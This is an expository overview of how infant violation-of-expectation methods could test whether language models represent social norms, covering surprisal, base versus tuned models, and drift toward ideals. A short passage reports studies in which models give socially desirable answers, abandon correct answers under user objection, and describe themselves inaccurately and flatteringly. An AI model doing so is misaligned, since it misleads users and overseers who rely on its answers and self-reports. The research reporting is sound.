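# Testing whether language models represent norms with violation-of-expectation methods

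## The question and the infant method it borrows

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and researchers can compare those probabilities. If the passage describes a guest leaving a dinner party, a typical model will assign a higher probability to "she thanked the host" than to "she insulted the host". Anyone who knows how guests ought to behave would make the same prediction, so the model may seem to have learned a rule of conduct.

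Two simpler explanations fit the result just as well. Guests thank their hosts far more often than they insult them, and a model could have learned how common each act is from its training text without representing what guests owe their hosts. The model may also be responding to the words alone, since "thanked" is a common verb and "thanked the host" is a familiar phrase from wedding speeches and television interviews. Both explanations appeal to surface regularities, which are patterns in the training text that can produce the right answer without any representation of a norm.

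Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who cannot explain their reactions. One method they use, called violation of expectation, is to show an infant two closely matched events, one of which breaks an expectation the infant is thought to have, and measure whether the infant responds more strongly to that one. It is an open question whether a similar test could distinguish a norm from a habit or a word pattern in a language model.

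A model may find a norm violation improbable for simpler reasons than the broken norm. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, examined surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is to a model in its context, which other researchers had linked to how novel people find a metaphor. Across eight model sizes and 154 stages of training, word frequency predicted people's ratings better than the models' probabilities did. The experiment in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) starts from several reasons why a phrase might be improbable: a rare pairing of words, a pairing that is odd given how the world is, a verb with an object it cannot take (such as "drink a laptop"), and reversed word order. A broken norm would be another factor affecting the same probability.

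### Norms, world models and normative world models

A norm is a group's standard for what its members must, may or must not do. Groups usually back their norms with sanctions, which are expressions of disapproval or penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists sanctions ranging from disapproving body language and open criticism through gossip and ostracism to physical violence.

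*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a regularity in a group's behavior as a norm only if the members' reactions to one another keep it in place and a similar group could have settled on a different one, as countries have with the side of the road they drive on. The paper repeats an example from research on animals in which every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source. This is not a norm, because the landscape explains the pattern. The paper is mainly about norms that arise among interacting agents, including groups of language models. Whether a single model represents the norms of human groups is a separate question. A model could in principle represent a norm it does not follow, as an anthropologist can know a village's rules without being bound by them.

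How often people do something also doesn't determine whether it is allowed. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a format for storing norms in a computer, with one slot for how often people do something and another for whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. In its example, eating on the bus is rare and not obligatory. Clearer everyday examples are driving slightly over the speed limit, which is common but forbidden, and wearing a top hat to the supermarket, which is rare but allowed. Someone who used frequency to judge what is permitted would get both wrong.

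"World model" is a looser term. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, notes that it has no single agreed definition and describes human world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". A world model contrasts with a shortcut, such as the one in Mitchell's example of a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network did well on photographs like those in its training set partly because it had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, and rulers appeared more often beside the malignant lesions in that set.

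Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", offer a definition precise enough to test. Call the state of the world W, and let α be the process that turns it into data, such as somebody writing an account of a dinner. Let f be the network's computation from that text up to some internal stage, and g a simple function, typically a linear one, that reads a result off the network's internal state. The network contains a world model if

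g(f(α(W))) = φ(W),

where φ is itself a simple or humanly understandable description of the world. For the dinner party, φ might be a person's labelling of each act as permitted or forbidden, and the test is whether g can recover those labels from inside the network.

Two features of this definition matter for norms. First, correct output is not enough to show that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and Li and his co-authors see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Second, they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the same labels straight from the input. They require this because many facts, such as which capital belongs to which country, can be roughly recovered just by counting which words occur together. Similarly, a readout that seemed to detect forbidden acts inside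 a network might only be detecting rude words.

A normative world model is an internal representation of which norms are in force, for whom and with what consequences, which the model uses to form expectations in new cases. The phrase is not an established technical term. This definition is stricter than the minimum set by Li and his co-authors, which requires a representation of the current state of the world but not of what follows from actions.

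### The rotating screen

The violation-of-expectation method began with an experiment about physics. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for an object they have just seen someone hide, and concluded that the object no longer exists for them. Others suspected that young infants cannot coordinate the movements a search requires. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) therefore sought a test that required infants only to look.

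They tested 21 infants of about five and a half months. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen that lay flat on the floor of a display and swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The infants watched this movement repeatedly until they were bored, defined as a fall of at least half in looking time. Then a yellow box appeared behind the screen, in its path. In both test events, the screen rose and hid the box. In the possible event, it stopped against the box at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees. The experimenters staged the impossible event with a one-way mirror and two identical displays, only one of which had a box in the screen's path. The observers who timed the infants' looking could not see the events and did not know their order.

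The infants had just seen the screen rotate 180 degrees many times, so if only novelty drew their attention, they should have looked longer at the new, shorter movement. If they believed the hidden box was still there and expected it to stop the solid screen, they should have looked longer at the full rotation, even though it was familiar. They looked longer at the full rotation on all three pairs of test trials, regardless of which event came first (p = 0.0004).

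One rival explanation remained, that infants simply find a large movement more interesting than a small one. Baillargeon and her co-authors repeated the experiment with 22 other infants, but moved the box to one side so that neither movement was impossible. The overall preference disappeared. Infants who saw the 180-degree movement first still looked longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials. The larger movement may therefore have briefly drawn some interest on its own, but too little to explain the main result. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) extended the work to younger infants. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) attributed the looking times to preferences for novelty and familiarity, and psychologists have argued about what looking time shows ever since.

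*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) explains the general reasoning behind the method. If infants look longer at an event that conflicts with some piece of knowledge than at a matched event that agrees with it, researchers infer that the infants have that knowledge, used it to form an expectation about the event, and noticed when the expectation failed. In this literature, "surprise" means only that the infants noticed the failed expectation, and they rarely make a surprised face.

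The inference holds only if nothing else explains the longer looking. Margoni and his co-authors, who defend the method, say researchers must routinely check for lower-level causes such as perceptual biases or a preference for the familiar. In 1985, the displaced box provided such a check by keeping the screen's movements the same while removing the conflict with physics.

Two further points about the method apply to machines too. First, it measures what someone expects, whether or not the expectation is correct. Infants of seven and a half months are surprised when a box stays up with only the middle third of its base on a support, even though a box can balance that way. Second, a lack of surprise is hard to interpret. An infant who knows that objects keep their properties may still show no surprise at a change because she never registered the property that changed.

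The equivalent of moving the box in the dinner party example would be to keep the final sentence but change whether the norm applies. For example, the party could be a comedy roast, where guests are supposed to insult the host. If the gap between "thanked" and "insulted" stayed the same, it would more likely be due to the words than to the norm. A smaller gap would be some evidence that the model represents the norm, but not conclusive evidence, since the word "roast" has its own associations. Machine versions of the method have so far mostly concerned physics, and *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a series of benchmarks that compare models' responses to plausible and implausible events in video. No published study appears to have carried out the full test for norms in a language model.

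### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. In a stock example used by Katz (2026) in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, a competent model gives "Paris" a much higher probability than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is". Training on vast amounts of text adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

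The two sentences about the host both begin with "she", so any difference in their probabilities comes from the probability of the verb after "she" and the probability of "the host" after that verb. A model might give "insulted" a low probability because it is a rarer word, and might give "the host" a higher probability after "thanked" because the phrase is common. A norm could also affect either probability, and the sentence probability combines all of these effects.

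Surprisal takes the place of an infant's looking time. It is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high when the word is improbable. Katz specifies that a model is "surprised" only in this information-theoretic sense, which does not imply feeling.

Researchers can also examine the model's hidden states. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's hidden state. The final layer's hidden states determine the next-token probabilities, but earlier ones may carry information that the probabilities obscure. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) search the hidden states for the difference between possible and impossible events, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire, because a sentence's probability also depends on many other things.

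It also matters which version of a model one tests. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of such models on how well their probabilities predicted more than 10,000 decisions people had made in bargaining and other multi-round games. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games the tuned models won by about four to one. The paper concludes that the further training shifts predictions towards behaviour that people endorse and away from the bluffing and retaliation they actually engage in. "Normative" in this study partly means what game theory prescribes, so the result does not carry over directly to table manners. It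 does give a reason to test both versions, because if only the tuned model disfavours the insult, its training in politeness may fully explain the result.

### Why not simply ask

Unlike an infant, a language model can answer "Is it wrong to insult your host?" It will almost certainly say yes, but etiquette advice in its training text says so in nearly those words, and instruction tuning rewards answers that people approve of. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) found a consistently large shift towards socially preferred answers when nine instruction-tuned models filled in ordinary rating-scale questionnaires.

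Models' accounts of their own conduct are even weaker evidence. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their behaviour under various conditions, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but was just as high, at 0.28, when they were asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general". The models also gave more flattering answers to questions about "you". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which used a different questionnaire, reports a correlation of 0.09 between what models said about themselves and how human raters judged their behaviour.

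Those studies concern self-description, but a question about hosts and guests is not about the model, so a study of grammar offers a closer parallel. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, and separately asked the model which was better English. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

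Asking still has some value. The largest models in that study, with 70 billion parameters or more, were more accurate when asked than when measured. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) argues that explicit judgments may draw on a real part of a model's knowledge of language, distinct from the part it uses to produce text. For norms, the part that shapes predictions matters first, because a normative world model is by definition something the model uses to form expectations. A model could state the rule about hosts perfectly and still predict what the guest does next from word frequencies alone.

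## What a model of norms would predict that a record of habits would not

Suppose a language model assigns a much higher surprisal to "she insulted the host" than to "she thanked the host". At least four explanations fit that result. They predict different results in other cases, so a test has to use those cases to distinguish between them.

### Four explanations of the same surprise

If word association causes the higher surprisal at norm violations, surprisal should depend on the wording. An insult phrased in familiar words, such as "she told the host what she thought of him", should be less surprising than an equally rude one in less familiar words.

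If the surprise comes from the rarity of the act, rewording should make little difference, and a harmless oddity, such as a guest walking backwards out of the door, should be as surprising as an equally uncommon insult.

A third possibility is that the model sorts events into good and bad and predicts good ones after a pleasant evening. Such a model would respond to misfortune much as to misconduct. For example, it would assign a low probability to the guest falling down the front steps, although falling breaks no norm.

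The remaining explanation is that the model represents the norm that guests owe their hosts courtesy. If so, it should assign the insult a higher probability at a comedy roast, where the norm is suspended, and when the speaker is a three-year-old, whom people don't hold to the norm. It should also predict that the other guests will disapprove.

All four could contribute at once, so the useful question is whether a represented norm explains anything that the other three do not.

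### Expecting that people will and expecting that they should

The word "expect" can refer to two kinds of belief, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. On her account, a social norm exists in a group when enough members know of a rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should follow it and may penalise them if they don't. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is not a social norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever others did or thought.

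Expectations about what people do usually match expectations about what others think they should do, which makes the two hard to tell apart. But a driver on a motorway may expect most cars to go slightly over the limit and also expect the police to think that none of them should.

This is a problem for transferring the infant method directly. A model that knew everything about traffic norms would not be surprised by a driver going slightly over the speed limit, because it would also know that drivers do this. Surprisal at the act mainly reflects the model's empirical expectation. Its normative expectation should show in what it predicts next, such as the driver braking at the sight of a patrol car, making an excuse or paying a fine.

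The table classifies acts by how common they are and by their status (whether a norm forbids them or leaves the choice to people). In every row, word association predicts that surprise depends on how familiar the phrase is.

| Act | Rarity of the act | Good-or-bad evaluation | Represented norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, optional: a diner orders coffee after the meal | Little surprise | Little surprise | Little surprise at the coffee; a penalty would be surprising |
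| Rare, optional: a shopper wears a top hat to the supermarket | High surprise | Little surprise | Surprise at the hat; a penalty would be surprising too |
| Common, breaks a requirement: a driver goes slightly over the limit | Little surprise | Some surprise, if speeding counts as bad | Little surprise at the speed; a penalty would not be surprising |
| Rare, breaks a requirement: a diner leaves without paying | High surprise | High surprise | High surprise at the act; a penalty would not be surprising |

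The top hat and speeding examples distinguish the explanations. If a model treats a fine as natural after speeding but bizarre after wearing a top hat, the rarity of the two acts cannot be the reason, because wearing a top hat is rarer. The first and last rows are nearly useless for this purpose, though they are the ones people think of first when writing examples of good and bad behaviour.

Evaluation is harder to rule out as an explanation. "Fine" is an unpleasant word, and a model might assign it a higher probability after any unpleasant event. A sharper test would hold the unpleasantness fixed and vary who is fined. A model that represents the norm should assign a higher probability to the police fining the driver than the passenger, which a general sense that something bad has happened would not predict.

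### Common in life and common in text

Filling in such a table takes care, because an act can be common in life but rare in text, or the reverse. Writers mention what is noteworthy and leave out what readers take for granted. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme described how this affects computers that learn from text. In the large collection of text they counted, "murdered" appeared more often than "exhaled", and people were described as late far more often than as punctual.

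Norm violations, such as lateness, tend to be noteworthy. Hardly anyone writes down that a diner paid the bill, but a diner who leaves without paying may make the local paper. A model that learned its frequencies from text could therefore overestimate how often people break norms and respond too weakly to a violation, even if it represented the norm well.

Reporting bias can also work in the other direction. Much of what people write about sleep is advice, and the advice tends to name the same recommended figure. A model could learn to give that figure as the typical night's sleep simply because the text repeats it, and its predictions would then appear to lean towards an ideal. The rarity explanation therefore depends on frequency in the training data, which outsiders usually cannot count. One way to avoid this problem is to invent a practice that no text mentions and state its frequency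 in the prompt.

### People mix the frequent with the good

Human judgments also mix frequency and value. *Folk Judgments of Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2015) argued that people's sense of what is normal draws on both the average and the ideal. The first of its three experiments found this mixture in explicit judgments of normality. The other two found that it helped to explain how people use gradable adjectives such as "tall", which apply to a greater or lesser degree. *Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2017) reported four studies in which descriptive and prescriptive judgments both influenced what people counted as normal.

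Judgments of possibility show a similar effect. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), Phillips and Cushman asked people whether various events were possible, and made some of them answer quickly. Those people were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than those who had time to think. Nearly everyone knows on reflection that a person can steal, but people seem to leave stealing out of the options when they answer quickly.

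Given these findings, a researcher who wants to sort acts into common and rare should preferably ask volunteers how many people out of a hundred do each act, because ratings of how "normal" it is would partly reflect approval. A model trained on text by people who judge normality this way could also pick up the mixture of frequency and value without representing any obligation. There is some evidence on whether models do show that mixture.

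### Do models' samples drift towards the ideal?

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, asked models three separate questions about an everyday quantity. For television, the questions were how many hours a person watches in a day on average, how many hours would be ideal, and simply how many hours a person watches in a day. Call the answers A (the average), I (the ideal) and S (the sample). The drift of the sample is

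α = (A − S) × sign(A − I),

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α means that the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so α is 0.11. Dividing by the distance between average and ideal, here 1.51, gives a normalised drift of about 0.07, or seven per cent of the way to the ideal.

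The first version of the paper, from February 2024, tested GPT-4 on 36 such categories taken from earlier research on people. The sample fell on the ideal side in 24 of them, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

The individual answers undermine this result. GPT-4's samples were 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day, 3.05 for minutes on social media, 2.88 for dollars of tax evaded and 3.20 for hours of sleep. Of the 36 samples, 32 lie between 2.4 and 6, regardless of category. No one could survive on 3.7 calories a day, but the answer counts as drift towards the ideal because both it and the ideal of 2,000 are below the average of 2,400. On the normalised measure, GPT-4's answer moved six times the distance from the average to the ideal.

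In 30 of the 36 categories, GPT-4's ideal was lower than its average, and most of the averages were well above 3. A program that answered "3" to every question would therefore fall on the ideal side of the average in 26 categories, two more than GPT-4 did. The pattern is clearer at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. In the forty categories that Sivaprasad and colleagues list at that setting, all the samples lie between 2 and 4, and thirty are exactly 3.

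People answering comparable questions did not do this. The human figures that Sivaprasad and colleagues reprint for comparison come from *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear and colleagues, 2020). People's sample was about 1,859 for daily calories and 2.87 hours for television, and their samples fell on the ideal side of the average in 28 of 39 categories. The normalised drifts of people and GPT-4 were uncorrelated (−0.02), which Sivaprasad and colleagues take as a sign that the model's ideals differ from ours. But if GPT-4 was mostly answering "about three", we would expect a correlation near zero whatever its ideals were.

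### The larger test and the invented hobby

The later version, which appeared at a conference in July 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, extends the everyday test to 500 quantities and 15 models. For GPT-4, ten prompts failed and in 46 cases the average equalled the ideal. In the remaining 444, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average 304 times, or 68 per cent, which is far more than chance would produce. The new list includes many quantities of which more is presumably better, such as trees planted, money saved and glasses of water drunk. For those, a habit of naming small numbers would push the sample away from the ideal. But the paper does not list the individual samples for the 500 quantities, so readers cannot check whether the habit persisted or how much of the 68 per cent it explains.

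The wording of the list is also a worry. "Number of glasses of water to drink in a day" sounds like a request for advice, and another item is the "amount of emergency savings recommended for a person". A model that gives an ideal in response to such items is answering them correctly.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment about an invented hobby called "glubbing". Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of a hundred people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. More hours earned better grades in one condition, fewer hours did in another, and hours near the middle earned the best grades in a control. GPT-4's estimate of the average was about 45 in all three conditions. The researchers also asked it to pick a sample number of hours, a hundred times per condition. These samples averaged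 44.95 in the control, 46.72 when more was better and 36.50 when less was better.

A default to small numbers cannot explain this, because the sampled numbers rose when the grades favoured high numbers and did not shift when the researchers removed the grades or assigned them at random. Reporting bias about glubbing cannot explain it either, because GPT-4 had read nothing about the hobby.

The results still call for caution because the full prompts changed more than the grades. One included doctors' advice to glub as much as possible, and the other included a warning of serious health risks. Given this advice, a model could read "pick a sample number" as a request for a sensible amount. When the researchers instead asked for one person's hours and added that the sample should follow the distribution, the downward drift shrank from about 8.5 hours to about 2, while the upward drift was nearly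 3. So some drift remains when the question is plainer, but its size depends heavily on the phrasing. Other models were less consistent. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, drifted upwards even when fewer hours earned the better grades.

The experiment copies one that Bear and colleagues ran with 1,200 people and a hobby called "flubbing". People's first number to come to mind moved away from their estimate of the average when the ideal was high or low, but not when it lay in the middle. The account that best fitted their answers was

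P(x) ∝ frequency(x) × e^value(x),

which means that the chance of an amount coming to mind is its frequency multiplied by a factor that grows with its value. A common amount still comes to mind if it is mediocre, and a splendid amount that nobody ever reaches does not.

It is less clear that models are sampling at all. In the control condition, the numbers GPT-3.5 had just seen had a standard deviation of 15, but its answers had a standard deviation of about 6. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this sort of failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. After that training, a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reproduce an ordinary bell curve even though it could see all its previous draws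 and the task involved no ideal. A gap between a model's sample and its stated average is therefore weak evidence of a pull towards the ideal, unless the gap changes direction when the ideal does, as it did with glubbing.

Instruction training does not fully explain the lean towards the ideal, because a base model showed it before instruction training. On the 500 quantities, the base version of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell on the ideal side 73 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 78 per cent of the time.

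In all five pairs of Llama models, the tuned version leaned further than its base version, which fits the finding of Shapira and colleagues that tuning moves predictions towards behaviour people endorse. The source of the base model's lean is unknown. In a 2025 online summary of *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, the researchers list the training text, the later tuning and "ghost-frequency effects" as candidates and say they have separated them only coarsely. Training text that repeats recommended amounts more often than actual ones would be enough to produce the lean.

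A companion experiment uses short descriptions from Bear and Knobe, such as six teachers or six holidays, instead of numbers of hours or calories. The model rates each description on a fixed scale for how average, how ideal and how good or typical an example it is. GPT-4 gave a two-month tour of Europe with a private limousine 0 out of 7 as an average holiday, 7 as an ideal one and 6.3 as an example of a holiday. The example rating fell on the ideal side of the average in 39 of 46 cases. Some of this lean towards the good is built in, because one of the three questions behind the example rating was whether the description was a "good example", but the holiday also scored 5.5 as a "prototypical" one.

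The glubbing and holiday results make it likely that some models mix frequency with value, roughly as people do, which counts against a pure record of habits. The results are not evidence that the models represent norms rather than make general evaluations, because an ideal is not a requirement. The glubbing prompts include no duty to glub and no penalty for glubbing too little. To test for norms, a new version could keep the same hours, add a club rule that members who exceed a limit such as 40 hours are expelled, and measure whether the model predicts that the club will expel the member who did 50.

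### If human norms are patterns too

Some researchers would challenge the contrast between a norm and a regularity. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people follow norms by predictive pattern completion, much as a language model continues a text. On their account, a person's brain responds to a familiar situation by completing the pattern of what someone like them does in situations like it, rather than by weighing up rewards. It draws on a lifetime of exposure to their culture.

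The theory is meant to explain five features of human norms: they depend on context, their content is largely arbitrary, people mostly follow them automatically, they can change quickly, and social sanctions keep them in place. The main alternative is rational-choice theory, in which people maximise some quantity such as utility. Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler because it does not require specifying in advance what people want.

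If this theory is right, people also only complete patterns, so doing the same is no objection to a language model. That counts against any test that treats prediction and norm representation as opposites. But the theory is an argument from simplicity that assumes human minds work like language models, so it cannot also serve as independent evidence that language models have what human minds have.

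Patterns differ in what they let a model predict. A model could learn that "insulted the host" is an uncommon phrase without learning that guests who insult their hosts lose their friends, except at a roast. Only a model that has learned the second pattern can predict what happens to the guest. Leibo and colleagues themselves distinguish norms from conventions and tie norms to sanctions. Whatever we call the mechanism, three of its consequences can still be tested.

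One prediction is that a model that represents norms should generalise to norms it has never encountered, even ones that reverse familiar norms, if the content of norms is largely arbitrary. Suppose a prompt describes a village where guests must insult the cooking and praise brings bad luck. The model should then assign a lower probability to a guest complimenting the soup than to a guest complaining about it, and do the same for the bread, which the prompt never mentioned. Word association and general evaluation would both make the compliment more likely.

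A second test is whether a model's surprise at the same act changes with context, as the act's status does. Leibo and colleagues point out that loud speech may be welcome outdoors and rude in a cinema, that a joke about one's own family may offend when aimed at a friend's, and that an act can be fitting for a judge and improper for a litigant. If a model were equally surprised by the act in both contexts, its surprise would not be at a broken norm. It is hard to change the context without also changing which words usually appear together.

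The third prediction concerns expected sanctions. It is the only one of the three that works for common violations such as speeding, where a researcher learns almost nothing from a model's surprise at the act. A model of norms can predict who will object, to whom, and how strongly. For example, it should expect someone who talks loudly in a cinema to get a frown, not a prison sentence. A model that tracked only how bad events are would have no reason to rule out the prison sentence, which is the worse event.

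Leibo and colleagues also separate explicit norms, which people can state precisely, as in a law, from implicit ones, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. They associate explicit norms with what a person currently has in mind and implicit norms with long-term memory. The nearest equivalents in a language model are a rule stated in the prompt and a norm absorbed in training, and a test can succeed with one and fail with the other. The example of the village where compliments are unlucky tests only a rule stated in the prompt. To test a norm absorbed in training, the prompt has to leave the norm unstated, as an experimenter must with an infant too young to be told a rule.

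## Infant experiments on fairness and loyalty as templates

Experimenters set up the situation by showing the infant events beforehand rather than by stating a rule. Margoni and colleagues sort these pretest trials into three kinds, all first used in experiments about physics.

### What infants see before the test

Introduction trials familiarise infants with parts of the test events. In the rotating-screen experiment, infants watched the bare screen swing over until they were bored. Simpler events need little or no introduction. Without any earlier trials, infants aged four and a half months looked longer when a gloved hand released a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

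Modulation trials give information that turns one of two acceptable test events into a violation. In the original example, 11-month-olds first watched a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and hit a toy bug on wheels. Some then saw a small cylinder send the bug to the far end of the track, and others saw a large cylinder do the same. If the medium cylinder had pushed the bug only halfway, infants who saw the small cylinder looked longer than those who saw the large one, since a lighter cylinder should not push the bug further than a heavier one. If the medium cylinder had sent the bug to the end, the two groups looked equally long, because any of the three cylinders might be able to do that.

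Hint trials show infants how an apparent violation could have come about. In one experiment, infants of five and a half months saw a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The rabbit never appeared in the window, and the infants looked longer at this event than at a short rabbit making the same trip. Other infants had first seen two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen. They looked equally long at the two trips, presumably because they thought one rabbit went behind the screen and the other came out.

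Infants sometimes think of an explanation for a violation without help, so a lack of surprise is ambiguous. Margoni and colleagues recommend repeating the test with that explanation ruled out. If the infants are now surprised, they had noticed the violation the first time and explained it away.

In the dinner party example, a modulation trial would first establish the comedy roast, which changes whether guests must be polite. A hint trial would keep the politeness norm but explain the insult another way, such as by having the guest rehearse a line from a play.

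Repetition alone does not always create an expectation. In one experiment, five-month-olds watched an experimenter bury an object at one spot in a sandbox and dig it up at another, five times in a row. On the sixth trial, the experimenter either repeated this or dug the object up where it was buried, and the infants looked equally long at both outcomes. If infants merely recorded habits, the change should have surprised them. Margoni and colleagues suggest that infants either discard a pattern they cannot make sense of or stop predicting. In another experiment, infants did learn a strange pattern after a hint trial showed that the object could shrink and grow.

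### Sharing toys and rewarding work

In *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) review many experiments in which infants watch someone divide things between two others. One experiment used 48 infants of about 19 months and two identical giraffe puppets. The giraffes danced until an experimenter arrived with two toys or two cookies, then cried "Yay, yay!" The experimenter gave each giraffe one item or gave both items to the same giraffe, then left. A third of the infants saw these events, and the rest saw one of two control versions.

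| What the infants saw | Looking at the unequal result (seconds) | Looking at the equal result (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Lively giraffes; the experimenter hands out the items | 19.5 | 13.4 |
| Motionless, silent giraffes; the experimenter hands out the items | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Lively giraffes; the experimenter lifts covers to reveal the items | 15.2 | 16.6 |

Infants looked longer at inequality only when someone had caused it and both recipients seemed alive. The condition with motionless giraffes rules out a visual preference for lopsided displays, because the final arrangement was just as lopsided. The condition with covers rules out an expectation that similar creatures have similar amounts.

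Neither control rules out the possibility that, by 19 months, infants have watched many adults share snacks evenly and simply expect the next one to do the same. The follow-up experiment, with 54 infants of about 21 months, made that explanation less plausible. An experimenter promised two women a sticker each if they put away a pile of toys, then left the room. Either both women tidied up or one did all the work while the other played. The experimenter came back, inspected the women's transparent toy boxes and gave each woman a sticker.

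Infants looked at the equal division for 58.4 seconds on average when only one woman had worked and 30.2 seconds when both had. The gap was about as large (66.9 against 38.3 seconds) when the experimenter had promised nothing in advance. So the equal division surprised infants only when one woman had been idle, which would not happen if they simply expected equal shares. The gap disappeared in a third version (33.9 against 38.8 seconds), in which the experimenter could not see into the boxes to know who had worked. One woman was idle in this version too, so her idleness alone apparently does not explain the longer looking.

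The results could still reflect a more detailed habit that the infants had noticed in adults, such as rewarding people they have seen working. The groups were also small, with only nine infants seeing each event in each version of the sticker experiment. The gap differed between versions, which is the key test, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.032 for the giraffes and p = 0.044 for the stickers).

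Researchers also disagree about when these expectations begin. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* describes experiments that found an expectation of fairness at ten months but not at six or nine months. Surian and colleagues cite more recent work that found it at four months.

### Who owes help to whom

Loyalty is owed only to some people, whereas fairness is supposed to apply to everyone, so an experimenter can test expectations about loyalty by changing who belongs to which group while keeping the act the same. Jin and Baillargeon (2017), in *Infants possess an abstract expectation of ingroup support*, showed 17-month-olds a woman who needed help to reach a goal and another woman who either helped or ignored her. Beforehand, the women had used made-up group names that put them in the same group, in different groups or in no particular group.

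When the women belonged to the same group, infants looked longer if the second woman ignored the first than if she helped. In the other two conditions, they looked about equally at helping and ignoring. Since the act of ignoring was the same in all three conditions, infants cannot have been reacting only to its appearance or to a general dislike of seeing someone go without help. Jin and Baillargeon conclude that infants expect help within a group and regard it as optional otherwise.

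When infants look equally long whether or not a stranger helps, they may understand that helping is optional, or they may have no idea what a stranger will probably do.

Infants could be matching group names as labels, or matching appearances, without thinking about groups. *When Are Similar Individuals a Group?* reports a control that used clothing. Twelve-month-olds expected one person to favour another who wore the same unfamiliar outfit, but not if one of the outfits served a practical purpose. The two people looked alike in both cases, so similarity alone did not produce the expectation.

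In *Infants expect ingroup support to override fairness when resources are limited*, Bian, Sloane and Baillargeon (2018) set fairness against loyalty. Children aged about one and a half or two and a half watched a puppet that had either two or three items and faced two other puppets, one from its own group and one from another. The puppet then gave away two items: one to each recipient, both to the member of its own group, or both to the outsider.

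When there were three items, enough for everyone present including the giver, children looked longer if either recipient got both of the items handed out than if each got one. When there were two items, enough only for the giver's own group, children looked longer if the recipients got one each or the outsider got both than if the group member got both.

This is a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor (how many items there are) with every level of another (who gets them). It is the best template among the infant experiments for testing language models, because the same division changes from expected to unexpected when only the number of items changes. Neither a preference for lopsided displays nor a general habit of equal sharing can explain that. An infant relying on habits would have to learn separately how people treat insiders and outsiders when things are scarce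 and when they are plentiful. That is possible, but it is much more to learn from a year and a half of watching people than a general habit of equal sharing.

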